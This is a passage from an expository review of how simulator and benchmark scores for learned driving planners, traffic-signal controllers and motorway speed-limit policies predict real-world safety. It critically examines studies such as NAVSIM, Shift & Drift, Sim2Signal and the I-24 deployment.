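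no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so leaving the road brings the whole score to zero however good the rest of the path is. Across eight systems, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. Taken alone, progress had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, staying on the road 0.71, time to collision 0.59, and avoiding collisions only 0.45.

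The largest disagreement between the two tests concerned a system called SafeDrive.

| System | No-collision score | Progress score | NAVSIM total (rank of 8) | Driving score (rank of 8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 (2nd) | 89.2 (1st) |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 (3rd) | 66.8 (5th) |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 (4th) | 76.2 (3rd) |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 (5th) | 73.9 (4th) |

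SafeDrive had the best scores of all eight systems for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. In the simulator, it ranked below two systems it had beaten on all three measures. The Bosch researchers blame excessive caution. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses few points in NAVSIM, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind schedule and collect penalties for slowness.

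This explanation is plausible in general but fits SafeDrive poorly, because SafeDrive had a higher progress score than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both overtook it on driving score. According to the study, the scoring rules behind these eight driving scores also leave out the penalties for slow driving and relax the time limit. Other traffic might explain the disagreement better, because vehicles in CARLA react to the car, while those in NAVSIM follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. Chance may also have contributed, since a system's driving score varies by about 5 points between runs and SafeDrive was 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt.

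The weak correlation for collisions doesn't show that avoiding them in an open-loop test is unimportant, because the eight systems barely differed on this measure. Their no-collision scores were all between 97.8 and 99.5, while their progress scores ranged from 78.7 to 91.3. With only eight systems, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.45 also runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9.

The score the study tried to predict also measures more than safety. Under the stricter CARLA rules, which the study used for the distance-error comparison, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50 and each penalty for slow driving multiplies it by 0.70. Two slow-driving penalties multiply it by 0.49, so a car penalised twice for driving slowly scores lower than one that hits a pedestrian once. CARLA is also a simulator, and whether its results agree with those of real vehicles needs separate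 evidence.

### Scaling up a single design

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo got a more encouraging result by comparing models of the same design. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, they used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers to train 84 models to predict how road users would move. The models ranged from 900,000 to 118 million parameters. Prediction loss fell as more computing power went into training.

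The researchers then briefly trained models from this series further to follow a route, and let them drive in 30-second simulated scenarios. Some of the other road users repeated recorded movements, and others reacted to the car. Every tenth of a second, the model generated 128 possible paths. The software chose one close to the average of the others, with an adjustable bonus for progress, and the car followed it until the next set was generated.

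A scenario counted as a failure if the car did any of the following:

- It got significantly further than the human driver had.
- It got significantly less far than the human driver had.
- It caused a collision.

Failures fell as training compute rose, along a curve of the same form as the one for prediction loss:

failures = a × Cᵇ + K

C is the amount of compute, b is negative, and K is the number of failures that would remain no matter how much compute one added. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their compute budgets spanned a little over two orders of magnitude, which is too narrow a range to establish such a law.

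The Waymo researchers think earlier studies found little agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results because those studies compared models that differed in design, size and training objective all at once. In the Waymo study, only scale varied. The researchers also adjusted the progress bonus so that all the models were about equally assertive, which removed differences in caution that might have changed the ranking.

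The definition of failure also makes agreement more likely. Two of its three conditions compare the car's progress with a human's, and the models had learned to predict human driving, so a better predictor should fail on those two conditions less often. The count combines all three kinds of failure, so collisions may have fallen more slowly than the total.

Waymo could reasonably use prediction loss to decide whether a larger version of the same model is worth testing further. A city comparing products from different companies is closer to the situation in the Bosch study, where the designs differ.

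Even within one design, a better average score may not mean better reactions in dangerous moments. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained policies on increasing amounts of Waymo data. The policies drove better in simulation with more data, and the best reinforcement learning policy covered 99% of the distance to its goal on average. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the policies' internal activity to test whether it contained information about where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. In near-collisions, information about the relevant vehicle often appeared too late.

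Jeon and colleagues also removed vehicles from the scenes at random. The policies drove worse, even though fewer vehicles should make driving easier, which suggests that they had come to depend on irrelevant vehicles. When the researchers changed a policy's internal activity to correct a wrong prediction about another vehicle, the car's planned path tended to become safer. Good predictions can therefore improve control, provided that they concern the right vehicle and come early enough. These research models were much simpler than a commercial driving system, so the result is a reason to check commercial systems for late reactions, not evidence that they react late.

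### Testing recovery without a full simulation

Full simulation is slow, and realistic camera images are hard to produce for every position a car might reach. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) propose a two-stage compromise in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*.

The first stage is much like an ordinary NAVSIM test. The planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path, receives a real recorded scene and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A program scores the path and calculates where the car would end up.

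For the second stage, the researchers reconstruct the recorded scene in three dimensions and generate images of it in advance, from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds. These positions are half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres on either side, and five metres apart along the road. The planner proposes a new path from each position. Positions near the end of the planner's first path count most, so the test mainly measures how the planner would recover from its own deviations. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average of the second-stage scores.

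Cao and colleagues tested the method on 83 planners and compared the results with closed-loop scores from nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic. The correlation was 0.89, up from 0.83 with a single stage. The method ran the planner an average of 13 times per scenario, while an eight-second closed-loop simulation ran it 80 times.

A separate check tested whether planners fail because the artificial images look wrong. A planner trained only on real images scored 62.3 on real scenes and 61.0 on artificial versions of the same scenes. When the artificial images showed the road from the displaced positions, its score fell to 44.2. Most of the decline therefore came from being in an unusual position, as the theory of compounding error predicts.

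The improvement from 0.83 to 0.89 is modest. The 83 planners included some very crude ones, such as programs that just keep the car moving as before, and correlations tend to be higher across such a wide range of quality than among good planners alone. The comparison with nuPlan used planners that received the exact positions of other road users, so it did not test the artificial images. Cao and colleagues don't claim that their scores predict performance on real roads.

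### Five planners in unfamiliar cities

Closed-loop scores have the same weakness as other test scores if the test scenes come from the same places as the training data. In *Shift & Drift* (July 2026), Canevaro, Yu and colleagues tested how well such scores carry over to other cities. They took five planners built for nuPlan, whose data come from North America and Singapore, and ran them without retraining on 1,182 scenarios from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco.

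The new scenarios came from drone recordings, which show people hidden behind parked vehicles. A car's own sensors miss these people, so a simulated car that leaves the recorded path may drive through a space that only looks empty. In each recording, the researchers let the planner drive one of the vehicles and simulated the next 15 seconds. The planners received the positions of other road users directly, so errors in recognising objects could not affect the results. The new scenarios had many more pedestrians and cyclists than the familiar ones.

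Scores run from 0 to 100, and a serious safety violation reduces a scenario's score to 0. The table shows results from runs in which other road users repeated their recorded movements. The last two columns cover only the new cities.

| Planner | Method | Familiar places | New cities | Distance covered, compared with the human | Scenarios with an at-fault collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
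| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 83% | 11% |
| PLUTO | Imitation learning plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 39% | 11% |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50% | 11% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation learning | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49% | 21% |
| PlanTF | Imitation learning | 84.3 | 34.0 | 36% | 14% |
| Recorded human driver | | 96.4 | 90.7 | 99% | 0% |

The top three planners were about one point apart in familiar places but up to 36 points apart in the new cities. The order changed less than the scores did, with CaRL still first, PlanTF still last, PLUTO down two places, and PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner each up one. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 6 / (5 × 24) = 0.70. When simulated vehicles reacted to the car, the correlation was 0.80. With only five planners, this is weak evidence of any relationship, because a random order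 would give 0.70 or more about 12% of the time.

The average also hides large differences between cities. In Sindelfingen, Diffusion Planner scored 49 and PLUTO 12. In Berlin, PLUTO scored 62 and Diffusion Planner 27, but a buyer there who relied on the overall scores would have had no reason to prefer PLUTO. The two planners look about equal overall because Sindelfingen supplied 490 of the 1,182 scenarios. If every city counted equally, PLUTO would average 47 and Diffusion Planner 33.

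Much of the decline in scores came from cars making less progress. CaRL and PDM-Closed had the same collision rate in the new cities, yet their scores differed by 24.5 points, mainly because PDM-Closed covered much less distance. It travelled less than a fifth as far as the human driver in a third of the scenarios, and PlanTF did so in almost half. A car that doesn't move can block an ambulance, but this is a different problem from hitting a cyclist, and a single score doesn't distinguish the two.

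A planner that barely moves also has fewer opportunities to hit anything. A rough adjustment is to divide each collision rate by the share of the human's distance that the planner covered. CaRL would then have about 13 collisions per 100 scenarios' worth of human driving distance, PDM-Closed 21, PLUTO 28, PlanTF 39 and Diffusion Planner 43. By this measure, the planners with equal unadjusted collision rates were not equally safe. Canevaro and colleagues don't give collision rates for the familiar places, so we can't tell how much more often the planners crashed in the new ones.

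The researchers also relaxed the scoring rules for the new cities. For example, they allowed a car to go up to 3 metres outside the drivable area instead of 0.3 metres, and reduced the minimum time to collision from one second to 0.5 seconds. They did this because the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under the original rules. Human drivers in dense traffic often pass close to others or briefly leave their lane to let someone through, and the original rules treated this as dangerous. Under the relaxed rules, the human drivers scored about 90. Scores from the familiar places and the new cities are therefore not strictly comparable, but the relaxed rules can only have made the planners' decline look smaller.

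The choice of scenarios inflates the human score against which the planners are compared. The researchers discarded scenarios in which the replayed human drive had an at-fault collision, left the drivable area or made too little progress, so the human collision rate was guaranteed to be zero. Scores also depend heavily on how other traffic behaves. When simulated vehicles reacted to the car, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.7 to 63.0, with no change to PLUTO itself.

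It is unclear how much of CaRL's success comes from reinforcement learning, which lets a policy make mistakes during training and learn to recover from them. CaRL was the only planner of its kind in the comparison, and its training rewarded progress, safety and comfort, which the benchmark also measures. Canevaro and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of the reward, the closed-loop training and the flexibility of the policy.

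### Changing one thing at a time

Moving from Singapore to Munich changes the road layout, the number of cyclists and the local driving style at once, so it doesn't show which one caused a failure. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) made more controlled comparisons in CARLA, using 100 pairs of routes with the same location and traffic. One route in each pair contained a standard CARLA situation, and the other changed a single element, for instance by replacing a pedestrian with an animal.

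Seven learned driving systems completed fewer routes without an infraction on the changed routes than on the unchanged ones, with success rates falling by 22.8% on average. A rule-based program with access to exact object positions succeeded on 95% of the changed routes, so most of them could be completed.

Some failures happened even though the system had detected the danger. In one scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. In one case, the driving system TransFuser++ correctly recognised a vehicle ahead but still planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle. A test of object recognition would have counted the detection as a success. In another scenario, a wall stood across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four best systems all failed, including TransFuser++, which has lidar and should be able to measure the distance to a wall whatever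 is printed on it.

The rank correlation between success on unchanged and changed routes was 0.82 across all seven systems, but exactly 0 among the four best. Four systems are too few to rule out a relationship, but D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern among image classifiers with nearly equal ordinary scores.

### Familiar streets, imprecise controls

The second part of Canevaro and colleagues' benchmark tests compounding error more directly. The planners drove in familiar places, but the simulator added random errors to their acceleration and steering commands. Real cars also fail to follow commands exactly, for example because of worn parts or a crosswind.

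The researchers used two kinds of error. Independent errors change at random at every step and tend to cancel out. Correlated errors persist for about half a second, so they push the car in one direction for several steps. The table shows the scores at the highest noise setting, with other road users repeating their recorded movements.

| Planner | No errors | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
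| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |

All five planners did worse with correlated errors than with independent ones, even though the benchmark's noise formula and settings imply that correlated errors were typically only about half as large at any one moment. Correlated errors did more harm because they pushed the same way for long enough to move the car into an unfamiliar position. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane for several seconds and then crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed in its lane.

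Correlated errors lowered the scores of the three planners that learned by imitation by 29 to 42 points, although their training had included artificially disturbed positions. This kind of training evidently doesn't guarantee recovery when the disturbance continues. PLUTO and CaRL were one point apart without errors and almost 24 points apart with them, so the ordinary closed-loop score didn't reflect most of the difference.

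In the new cities, the same correlated errors lowered the planners' scores by only 4 to 11 points, probably because the planners were already failing many scenarios there. The researchers chose the size of the errors, which they describe as a standard stress test, and did not measure them on real vehicles. The results therefore show which planners recover better from a disturbance, but not how often a real car would drift out of its lane.

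## Traffic signals: from simulator to intersection

A traffic signal stays in one place, so a developer can model its junction in detail, including its lanes and usual traffic. A learned controller will still meet conditions that the model lacked, such as failed detectors, lights that take time to change, and drivers who pull away slowly in snow. Like a self-driving car, the controller also affects what it observes next, because each green light shortens one queue while others grow.

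### How a controller learns to time the lights

The controller chooses among phases, which are sets of movements that can have a green light together, such as north–south traffic going straight. Every few seconds, the controller receives the number of vehicles in each lane and the current phase, and either keeps that phase or requests another. It then gets a reward, often a penalty for each waiting vehicle.

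Many controllers learn by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward they can expect if they choose phase a in traffic state s. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the controller just received, s′ is the new traffic state, and the maximum is over the phases a′ it could choose next. The constant γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. Suppose ten vehicles are waiting, so r is −10, and the best estimate for the next state is −50. With γ = 0.9, the target is −10 + 0.9 × (−50) = −55. After training, the controller picks the phase with the highest estimate.

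A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that makes these estimates. PressLight, another learned controller, is rewarded for reducing "pressure", the difference between the traffic on the roads into a junction and on the roads out of it. This reduces its incentive to send vehicles into a street that is already full.

Developers often train controllers on hundreds of hours of traffic in SUMO or CityFlow, open-source simulators that move each vehicle individually by rules for following distance, acceleration and braking. Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025) write in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation* that a controller may do worse on real roads than in simulation because of unmodelled traffic dynamics, sensor noise and unpredictable drivers.

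### Four sources of the gap

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of mismatch matters. They trained controllers in CityFlow and then tested them in SUMO, which stood in for the real world. Because they controlled both simulators, they could introduce one mismatch at a time. They used ten road networks with one to 16 signals each, two each from Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Before adding any mismatch, they adjusted the vehicles so that each controller's average travel time differed by less than 20 seconds between the simulators.

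| Source of the gap | What differs from training | Settings tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | What the sensors report about the traffic | 16: counting errors, failed detectors, short detection range, and all three together |
| Action | What the lights do with the controller's request | 9: four delays of 20 to 60 seconds, and five sets of rules about when the phase may change and what may follow |
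| Transition | How the traffic moves afterwards | 4: lightly loaded vehicles, heavily loaded vehicles, rain, snow |
| Reward | What the city wants from its signals | 4: emphasis on efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness |

The researchers tried 18 remedies on two controllers, DQN and PressLight, for a total of 3,760 runs. For the first three sources, they measured the gap as the average travel time in SUMO minus that in CityFlow. For the reward gap, the city's goal differs from the one used in training, so they instead measured regret, which is how far a controller falls short of one trained directly on the city's goal.

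Every source of the gap made the controllers perform worse. Delayed action had the highest median gap and phase-order rules had one of the lowest, with observation and transition gaps in between. However, a low median can hide very bad cases. In the single-signal Tempe network, average travel time under DQN was 159 seconds when the rules only set minimum and maximum green times, but one set of phase-order rules raised it to 1,007 seconds. The controller made 255 forbidden requests in an hour, and each time the lights stayed as they were while queues grew elsewhere.

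Weather also had very uneven effects. The simulated snow cut acceleration from 2.6 to 0.5 metres per second squared and normal braking from 4.5 to 1.5. DQN's average travel time at the Tempe signal was 167 seconds in rain but 1,179 in snow. At the single Bullhead City signal, rain alone raised it from 127 seconds to 2,147.

### Why delay does so much damage, and why it is easy to repair

Some cities show drivers a countdown before the lights change, so a controller's decision takes effect only after the countdown ends. Al Rafi and colleagues had the controller make a decision every ten seconds and delayed each one by 20 to 60 seconds, so two to six decisions were always waiting to take effect. A controller trained without delay detects a long queue and chooses a green light for it. Ten seconds later the queue is still there, so it makes the same decision again. By the time the last of these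 decisions takes effect, the queue may be gone and another may have formed on the side road.

The table shows DQN's average travel time in SUMO, in seconds. Delayed-Q compensates for the delay by predicting the traffic at the time its decision will take effect. Oblivious-Q trains with the delay but still acts on the current traffic. The fixed plan gives each phase 30 seconds in turn and uses no sensors, so the delay doesn't affect it.

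| Network | No delay | 20-second delay | Delay, with Oblivious-Q | Delay, with Delayed-Q | Fixed plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tempe, 1 signal | 151 | 516 | 509 | 167 | 198 |
| Tempe, 16 signals | 82 | 554 | 390 | 96 | 133 |
| Bullhead City, 1 signal | 127 | 2,171 | 238 | 139 | 183 |
| Bullhead City, 3 signals | 145 | 847 | 659 | 197 | 194 |
| Cologne, 1 signal | 55 | 188 | 174 | 58 | 114 |
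| Cologne, 3 signals | 71 | 346 | 348 | 85 | 169 |
| Ingolstadt, 1 signal | 36 | 138 | 97 | 46 | 54 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 signals | 83 | 498 | 502 | 136 | 107 |
| Hangzhou, 1 signal | 114 | 356 | 334 | 327 | 277 |
| Hangzhou, 16 signals | 359 | 1,070 | 873 | 622 | 559 |

The learned controller beat the fixed plan on all ten networks when there was no delay, but lost on all ten with a 20-second delay and no remedy. At the single Bullhead City signal, only 112 vehicles got through in an hour, compared with 1,370 when the controller used Delayed-Q. The fixed plan is a crude default, so a plan that engineers had tuned to each junction would probably have been harder to beat.

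MaxPressure is a hand-written rule that gives a green light to the phase with the largest difference between upstream and downstream queues. It also did worse than the fixed plan on all ten networks when its decisions took effect 20 seconds late, so learning isn't the cause of this failure. Both controllers base their decisions on traffic that will have changed by the time those decisions take effect.

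The delay is comparatively easy to correct for because the controller already has most of the information it needs, including which requests are waiting. Delayed-Q can start from the current queues, simulate those requests in order, and choose a phase for the predicted traffic. Training with the delay but without this prediction helped much less, as the Oblivious-Q column shows. The prediction can help even when the assumed delay is wrong. Delayed-Q was set to 20 seconds in every case, but with a real delay of 60 seconds it still cut the average travel time in the larger Tempe network from 526 seconds to 140. It helped little at the single Hangzhou signal.

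### Estimating a change or learning to ignore it

Most remedies for a simulation-to-reality gap either estimate what has changed, as Delayed-Q does, or try to make the controller insensitive to the change. Domain randomisation, for example, takes the second approach by varying the simulator in every training episode so that the controller learns to handle many conditions.

Al Rafi and colleagues found that remedies that estimated the change tended to recover the most performance. When sensors miscounted vehicles, for instance, one remedy reconstructed the true counts before passing them to the controller, while four others trained the controller on a summary of the counts meant to leave out the errors. Reconstruction had the lowest median gap across all the observation settings. In the larger Tempe network, when the counting error had a standard deviation of ten vehicles, DQN's average travel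 time was 240 seconds without a remedy, 113 with reconstruction, and from 119 to 267 with the other four remedies.

A likely reason is that a controller trained not to react to errors in a count also reacts less to real differences in that count, which it needs to identify the longest queue. Reconstruction removes some of the error and keeps those differences.

An exception to this pattern is the larger Ingolstadt network, where, with the same counting error, domain randomisation cut travel time to 143 seconds, compared with 215 for reconstruction. Domain randomisation also worked best for rules about the order of phases, when the researchers combined it with a shield that replaced anything forbidden with the controller's highest-ranked permitted request.

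For changes in how vehicles move, one way to estimate the difference is grounding. It corrects the simulator by replacing the controller's action a with another action â during training:

â = h(s, f(s, a))

As Turnau and colleagues describe it, the model f, trained on data from the real road, predicts the traffic that would follow action a in state s. The model h, trained on data from the simulator, finds the action that would produce the same traffic in the simulator. If a green light in snow clears only half the queue it would clear in the simulator, the simulator carries out whichever action leaves about half the queue, and the controller learns not to count on a full clearance. Turnau and colleagues extended the method to groups of signals by giving both models information from neighbouring junctions.

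In the snow tests, a version of grounding that accounts for its own uncertainty cut the average travel time at the single Bullhead City signal from 2,187 seconds to 143. The basic version recovered almost nothing across the transition settings as a whole. Al Rafi and colleagues allowed remedies up to 100 one-hour episodes in the stand-in for the real world. A city using such a remedy would have to let partly trained controllers run its lights for up to 100 hours to gather data.

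### When a remedy makes things worse

The single Ingolstadt signal had the lightest congestion of the ten networks. With moderate counting errors and no remedy, DQN's average travel time there was 40 seconds. Domain randomisation raised it to 95 seconds. With the same errors, reconstruction, the remedy that did best overall, raised PressLight's average from 43 seconds to 159.

The remedies had little room to improve results here because the original controllers already handled the errors, and each remedy replaced them with newly trained controllers that could be worse. Domain randomisation also trained the controller for far worse conditions than it later encountered. Every training episode combined counting errors with a limited detection range and a 10% to 30% chance that each detector had failed.

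Some retrained PressLight controllers seem to have stopped responding to traffic. Three different remedies, under several sensor faults, produced the same average travel time of 158 seconds and the same 1,138 vehicles served in the hour, compared with about 1,700 for the original controller. Identical results under different faults suggest that these controllers were following one routine regardless of the sensor readings.

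Failed detectors caused the smallest median gap of any sensor problem, but for DQN even the best remedy tended to make the controller perform worse than it did with no remedy. Detector failures are common. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter reported no data. A city therefore can't assume that a published remedy makes a controller safer, and would have to compare the controller with and without it at its own junctions.

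A remedy for the reward gap can fail in a similar way. Of the three remedies tested, only the one that estimated the city's priorities from the overall scores of trial controllers improved on doing nothing. It was also the only one that kept the original controller as an option, so it couldn't do worse. The other two had to pick from the controllers they had trained, and their median results were worse than doing nothing.

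The researchers first defined fairness mainly by how evenly a junction served its approach roads. A gridlocked junction scored better than one that worked and was reasonably fair, because gridlock held up all the roads about equally. The researchers noticed this and added a penalty for waiting.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The "real" setting in these tests is a simulator, SUMO, so good results there show only that a controller can cope with the differences the researchers introduced. Apart from the combined sensor faults, they introduced these differences one at a time, but a snowstorm can slow traffic and blind detectors at once. They also ran each test with a single random seed, so any figure here could change if the controller were retrained, as D'Amour and colleagues' results for image classifiers did. The figures for most remedies also look better than they should, because they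 average the best five of up to 100 evaluations, while an unrepaired controller was evaluated only once.

Pedestrians are missing altogether, and the main measure is travel time. A controller could shorten journeys by switching phases often and force more drivers to brake hard. SUMO can't show the resulting crashes because it turns would-be collisions at junctions into emergency stops. For the safety setting, the researchers counted near-misses by time to collision:

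TTC = distance to the vehicle ahead / (own speed − its speed)

A time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds counted as a conflict. For example, a car 10 metres behind another and moving 8 metres per second faster has a TTC of 1.25 seconds. The measure covers only rear-end conflicts, so it leaves out those involving a driver turning across oncoming traffic or a person still on the crossing when the lights change.

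### One junction or a whole family

Developers often compare signal controllers on a handful of junctions, and the ranking can depend on which junctions they pick. In both Bullhead City networks, the average travel times under DQN and PressLight differed by no more than about two seconds when the sensors worked. The table shows how those times changed when Al Rafi and colleagues added counting errors with a standard deviation of five vehicles and used no remedy.

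| Network | DQN, accurate counts | DQN, counting errors | PressLight, accurate counts | PressLight, counting errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullhead City, 1 signal | 127 | 1,107 | 129 | 132 |
| Bullhead City, 3 signals | 145 | 259 | 147 | 2,209 |

PressLight did better on the single signal and DQN did better on the group of three, so someone who tested only one of these networks would choose the worse controller for the other. With these errors, DQN was faster than PressLight on seven of the ten networks, but its travel time averaged 286 seconds, compared with 199 for the fixed plan and 136 for MaxPressure, the hand-written rule. With the best remedy for each case, the two learned controllers were more alike, and their remaining gaps were within a factor of two of each other in 76% of cases.

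Testing two controllers on a small sample of junctions can easily favour the wrong one. If one controller is better at 60% of a city's junctions and a tester picks three at random, the other will win at two or more of them with probability 0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.35. Developers who choose test junctions because earlier papers used them can't calculate the chance of error this way, since those junctions weren't chosen at random.

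In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jayawardana and colleagues (2022) ranked learning methods on a few selected tasks and then on whole families of related tasks, including intersections with different layouts and traffic levels. The two rankings often differed substantially, which casts doubt on claims about which methods are best.

Some of the same researchers later built *IntersectionZoo* (2025), a set of simulations based on 16,334 real intersections with traffic lights in ten US cities. Its task is to control vehicles to reduce emissions, not to time the lights, but the same approach would suit signal controllers. With so many intersections, a tester can draw a random sample, see how widely results vary, and weight them by the mix of intersections in a particular city. The sample still wouldn't reveal simulator faults that affect every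 intersection.

### Rules the controller cannot override

A learned controller doesn't usually switch the lamps itself. It sends requests to a conventional signal controller, which applies fixed rules:

- **Minimum green:** a phase that has just started must last long enough for people to react and move.
- **Clearance:** yellow and all-red periods give those already in the junction time to leave.
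- **Conflicts:** movements whose paths cross can't have an unrestricted green light together.

Engineers set these rules for each junction. The configuration of openTLC, an open-source controller described in *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers* (2026), lists the movements that conflict and the clearance times for each direction. In North American signal cabinets, a separate device called a conflict monitor also checks the electrical signals to the lamps. If it detects two conflicting greens, it overrides the controller and sets the lights flashing.

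These rules greatly limit the harm that a bad policy can do. When DQN made 255 forbidden requests in an hour at the Tempe signal, the rules blocked them all. This caused a long queue, which could delay an ambulance, but the policy couldn't give two crossing streams of traffic a green light at the same time.

The rules have their own assumptions, though. US engineers commonly set the yellow time on a flat road with the formula

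yellow = t + v / (2a)

where t is the driver's reaction time, v the approach speed and a the braking rate. With a reaction time of one second, a speed of 13.4 metres per second (30 miles per hour) and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the yellow lasts 3.2 seconds. At the braking rate that Al Rafi and colleagues used for snow, 1.5 metres per second squared, it would have to last 5.5 seconds. Unless drivers slow down, some could neither stop nor reach the junction before red. A fixed rule protects people only in the conditions its designers had in mind, just as a learned policy does.

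Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the learned software to a real signal controller, which receives requests and applies its timing rules as it would on the street. This can expose delays and refused requests that an idealised simulator leaves out.

*MDRC* (2026) describes such a test at a real intersection. Radars sent readings to a roadside computer, which passed them to a central server. Software on the server compensated for corrupted readings and sent back a recommended signal phase. The roadside computer checked that the phase existed and respected the timing limits, and a commercial signal controller then enforced its own limits. The test showed that a prototype could work with physical sensors, communication links and a commercial controller, but it didn't measure whether the intersection became safer.

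### Learned speed limits on a real motorway

The most extensive live evidence comes from a related system that sets speed limits. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a … Variable Speed Limit Control System* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The road carries about 160,000 vehicles a day and has stop-and-go traffic every weekday morning. The signs show lower limits on the approach to a queue to warn drivers to slow down, which should prevent some rear-end crashes.

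Every 30 seconds, each sign's controller chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. It receives the traffic speed and density from two nearby radar sensors and the limit chosen for the next sign down the road. Training rewarded it for avoiding high limits in congestion, lowering limits gradually before a queue, and keeping them high when the road was clear. The researchers trained eight controllers with a shared policy on a simulated seven-mile stretch, assuming that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. They then tested the policy on a simulation of the full westbound route, with 34 signs.

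Four rules constrain the policy on the real road:

- From one sign to the next, the limit can't fall by more than 10 miles per hour.
- The limit must stay reasonably close to the actual speed of traffic.
- No sign can exceed the local maximum.
- No single sign can show a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it, as in the sequence 30, 60, 50.

The software enforces the first rule by removing forbidden limits before the policy chooses one. It enforces the other rules mostly by changing the policy's choice afterwards. The traffic management centre's own software checks the limits again before the signs display them. For more than two months before launch, the policy ran in shadow mode, receiving live traffic data without controlling any signs.

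The policy took control on 8 March 2024 and made about 34 million decisions in its first six months. The researchers report that up to 98% of its decisions needed no correction, but this excludes signs with lower local maximums, where the policy regularly chose limits that were too high because it had trained on identical signs. With those signs included, the share was 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. The 98% figure also averages in quiet hours. In the eastbound peak, when the limits matter most, the share was 86.5% even without the signs that have lower maximums. None of these figures measures how often the software removed an option before the policy chose.

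*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), by the same team, measured the mismatch between simulated and real traffic data and concluded that the policy was robust to it. Signs that behave robustly may still not reduce crashes, so the later study also examined warnings and crash records.

Zhang and colleagues used cameras along four miles of the road to check the warnings on 15 weekday mornings. The last sign a vehicle passed before slowing below 30 miles per hour should have shown 30. The learned policy met this standard in 88.6% of cases, compared with 74.4% for an older rule-based program that ran in the background on the same data. False warnings were about equally rare for both.

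This result depended heavily on the test data. The policy missed 11.4% of the necessary warnings when the researchers judged it with camera data, but only 2.0% when they used the same radar data that the policy used to make its decisions. The radar averages speeds over time and across lanes, so it misses short slowdowns that the cameras record. An evaluation based on a system's own sensors will tend to miss errors caused by gaps in that sensor data.

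The policy also reacted faster than the older program to unexpected congestion, such as a queue after a crash. It lowered the limit in less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes. Traffic management staff took more than nine minutes to record such events, and some now check the cameras when they see unusual sign changes.

The signs began working in June 2023, and the crash figures compare the year before with the year after. Zhang and colleagues separated crashes that happened while the nearest sign showed a reduced limit from those that happened while it showed the maximum. For the earlier year, they calculated when the signs would have shown reduced limits.

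| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduced limit in force | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Maximum limit in force | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The study's abstract gives a 26% reduction in the crash rate, which seems to be the 14% fall and the 12% rise added together. The total number of crashes barely changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5.5%. Comparing periods with reduced limits to periods when the signs showed the maximum is reasonable, since a sign showing the maximum can't warn anyone. But this assumes that, without the reductions, crashes in the first group would have risen as much as in the second, and the study has no similar road without signs to test this.

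Chance could explain some of the decline. The monthly rates work out to about 221 crashes under reduced limits in the first year and 190 in the second. If crashes occur independently, random variation alone would produce a difference this large about one time in eight. Secondary crashes, those caused by an earlier crash, fell from about 86 to 43, a drop that chance would rarely produce. This drop is better evidence of a safety benefit, and it is consistent with the purpose of the warnings.

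The benefit may not be due to the learned policy, because the older program ran the signs for most of the year after June 2023 and the learned policy ran them for only the last three and a half months. The crash data are evidence about variable speed limits in general, but they can't show whether the learned policy prevents more crashes than the rules it replaced.

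## Power grids: learned controllers under outages and unfamiliar loads

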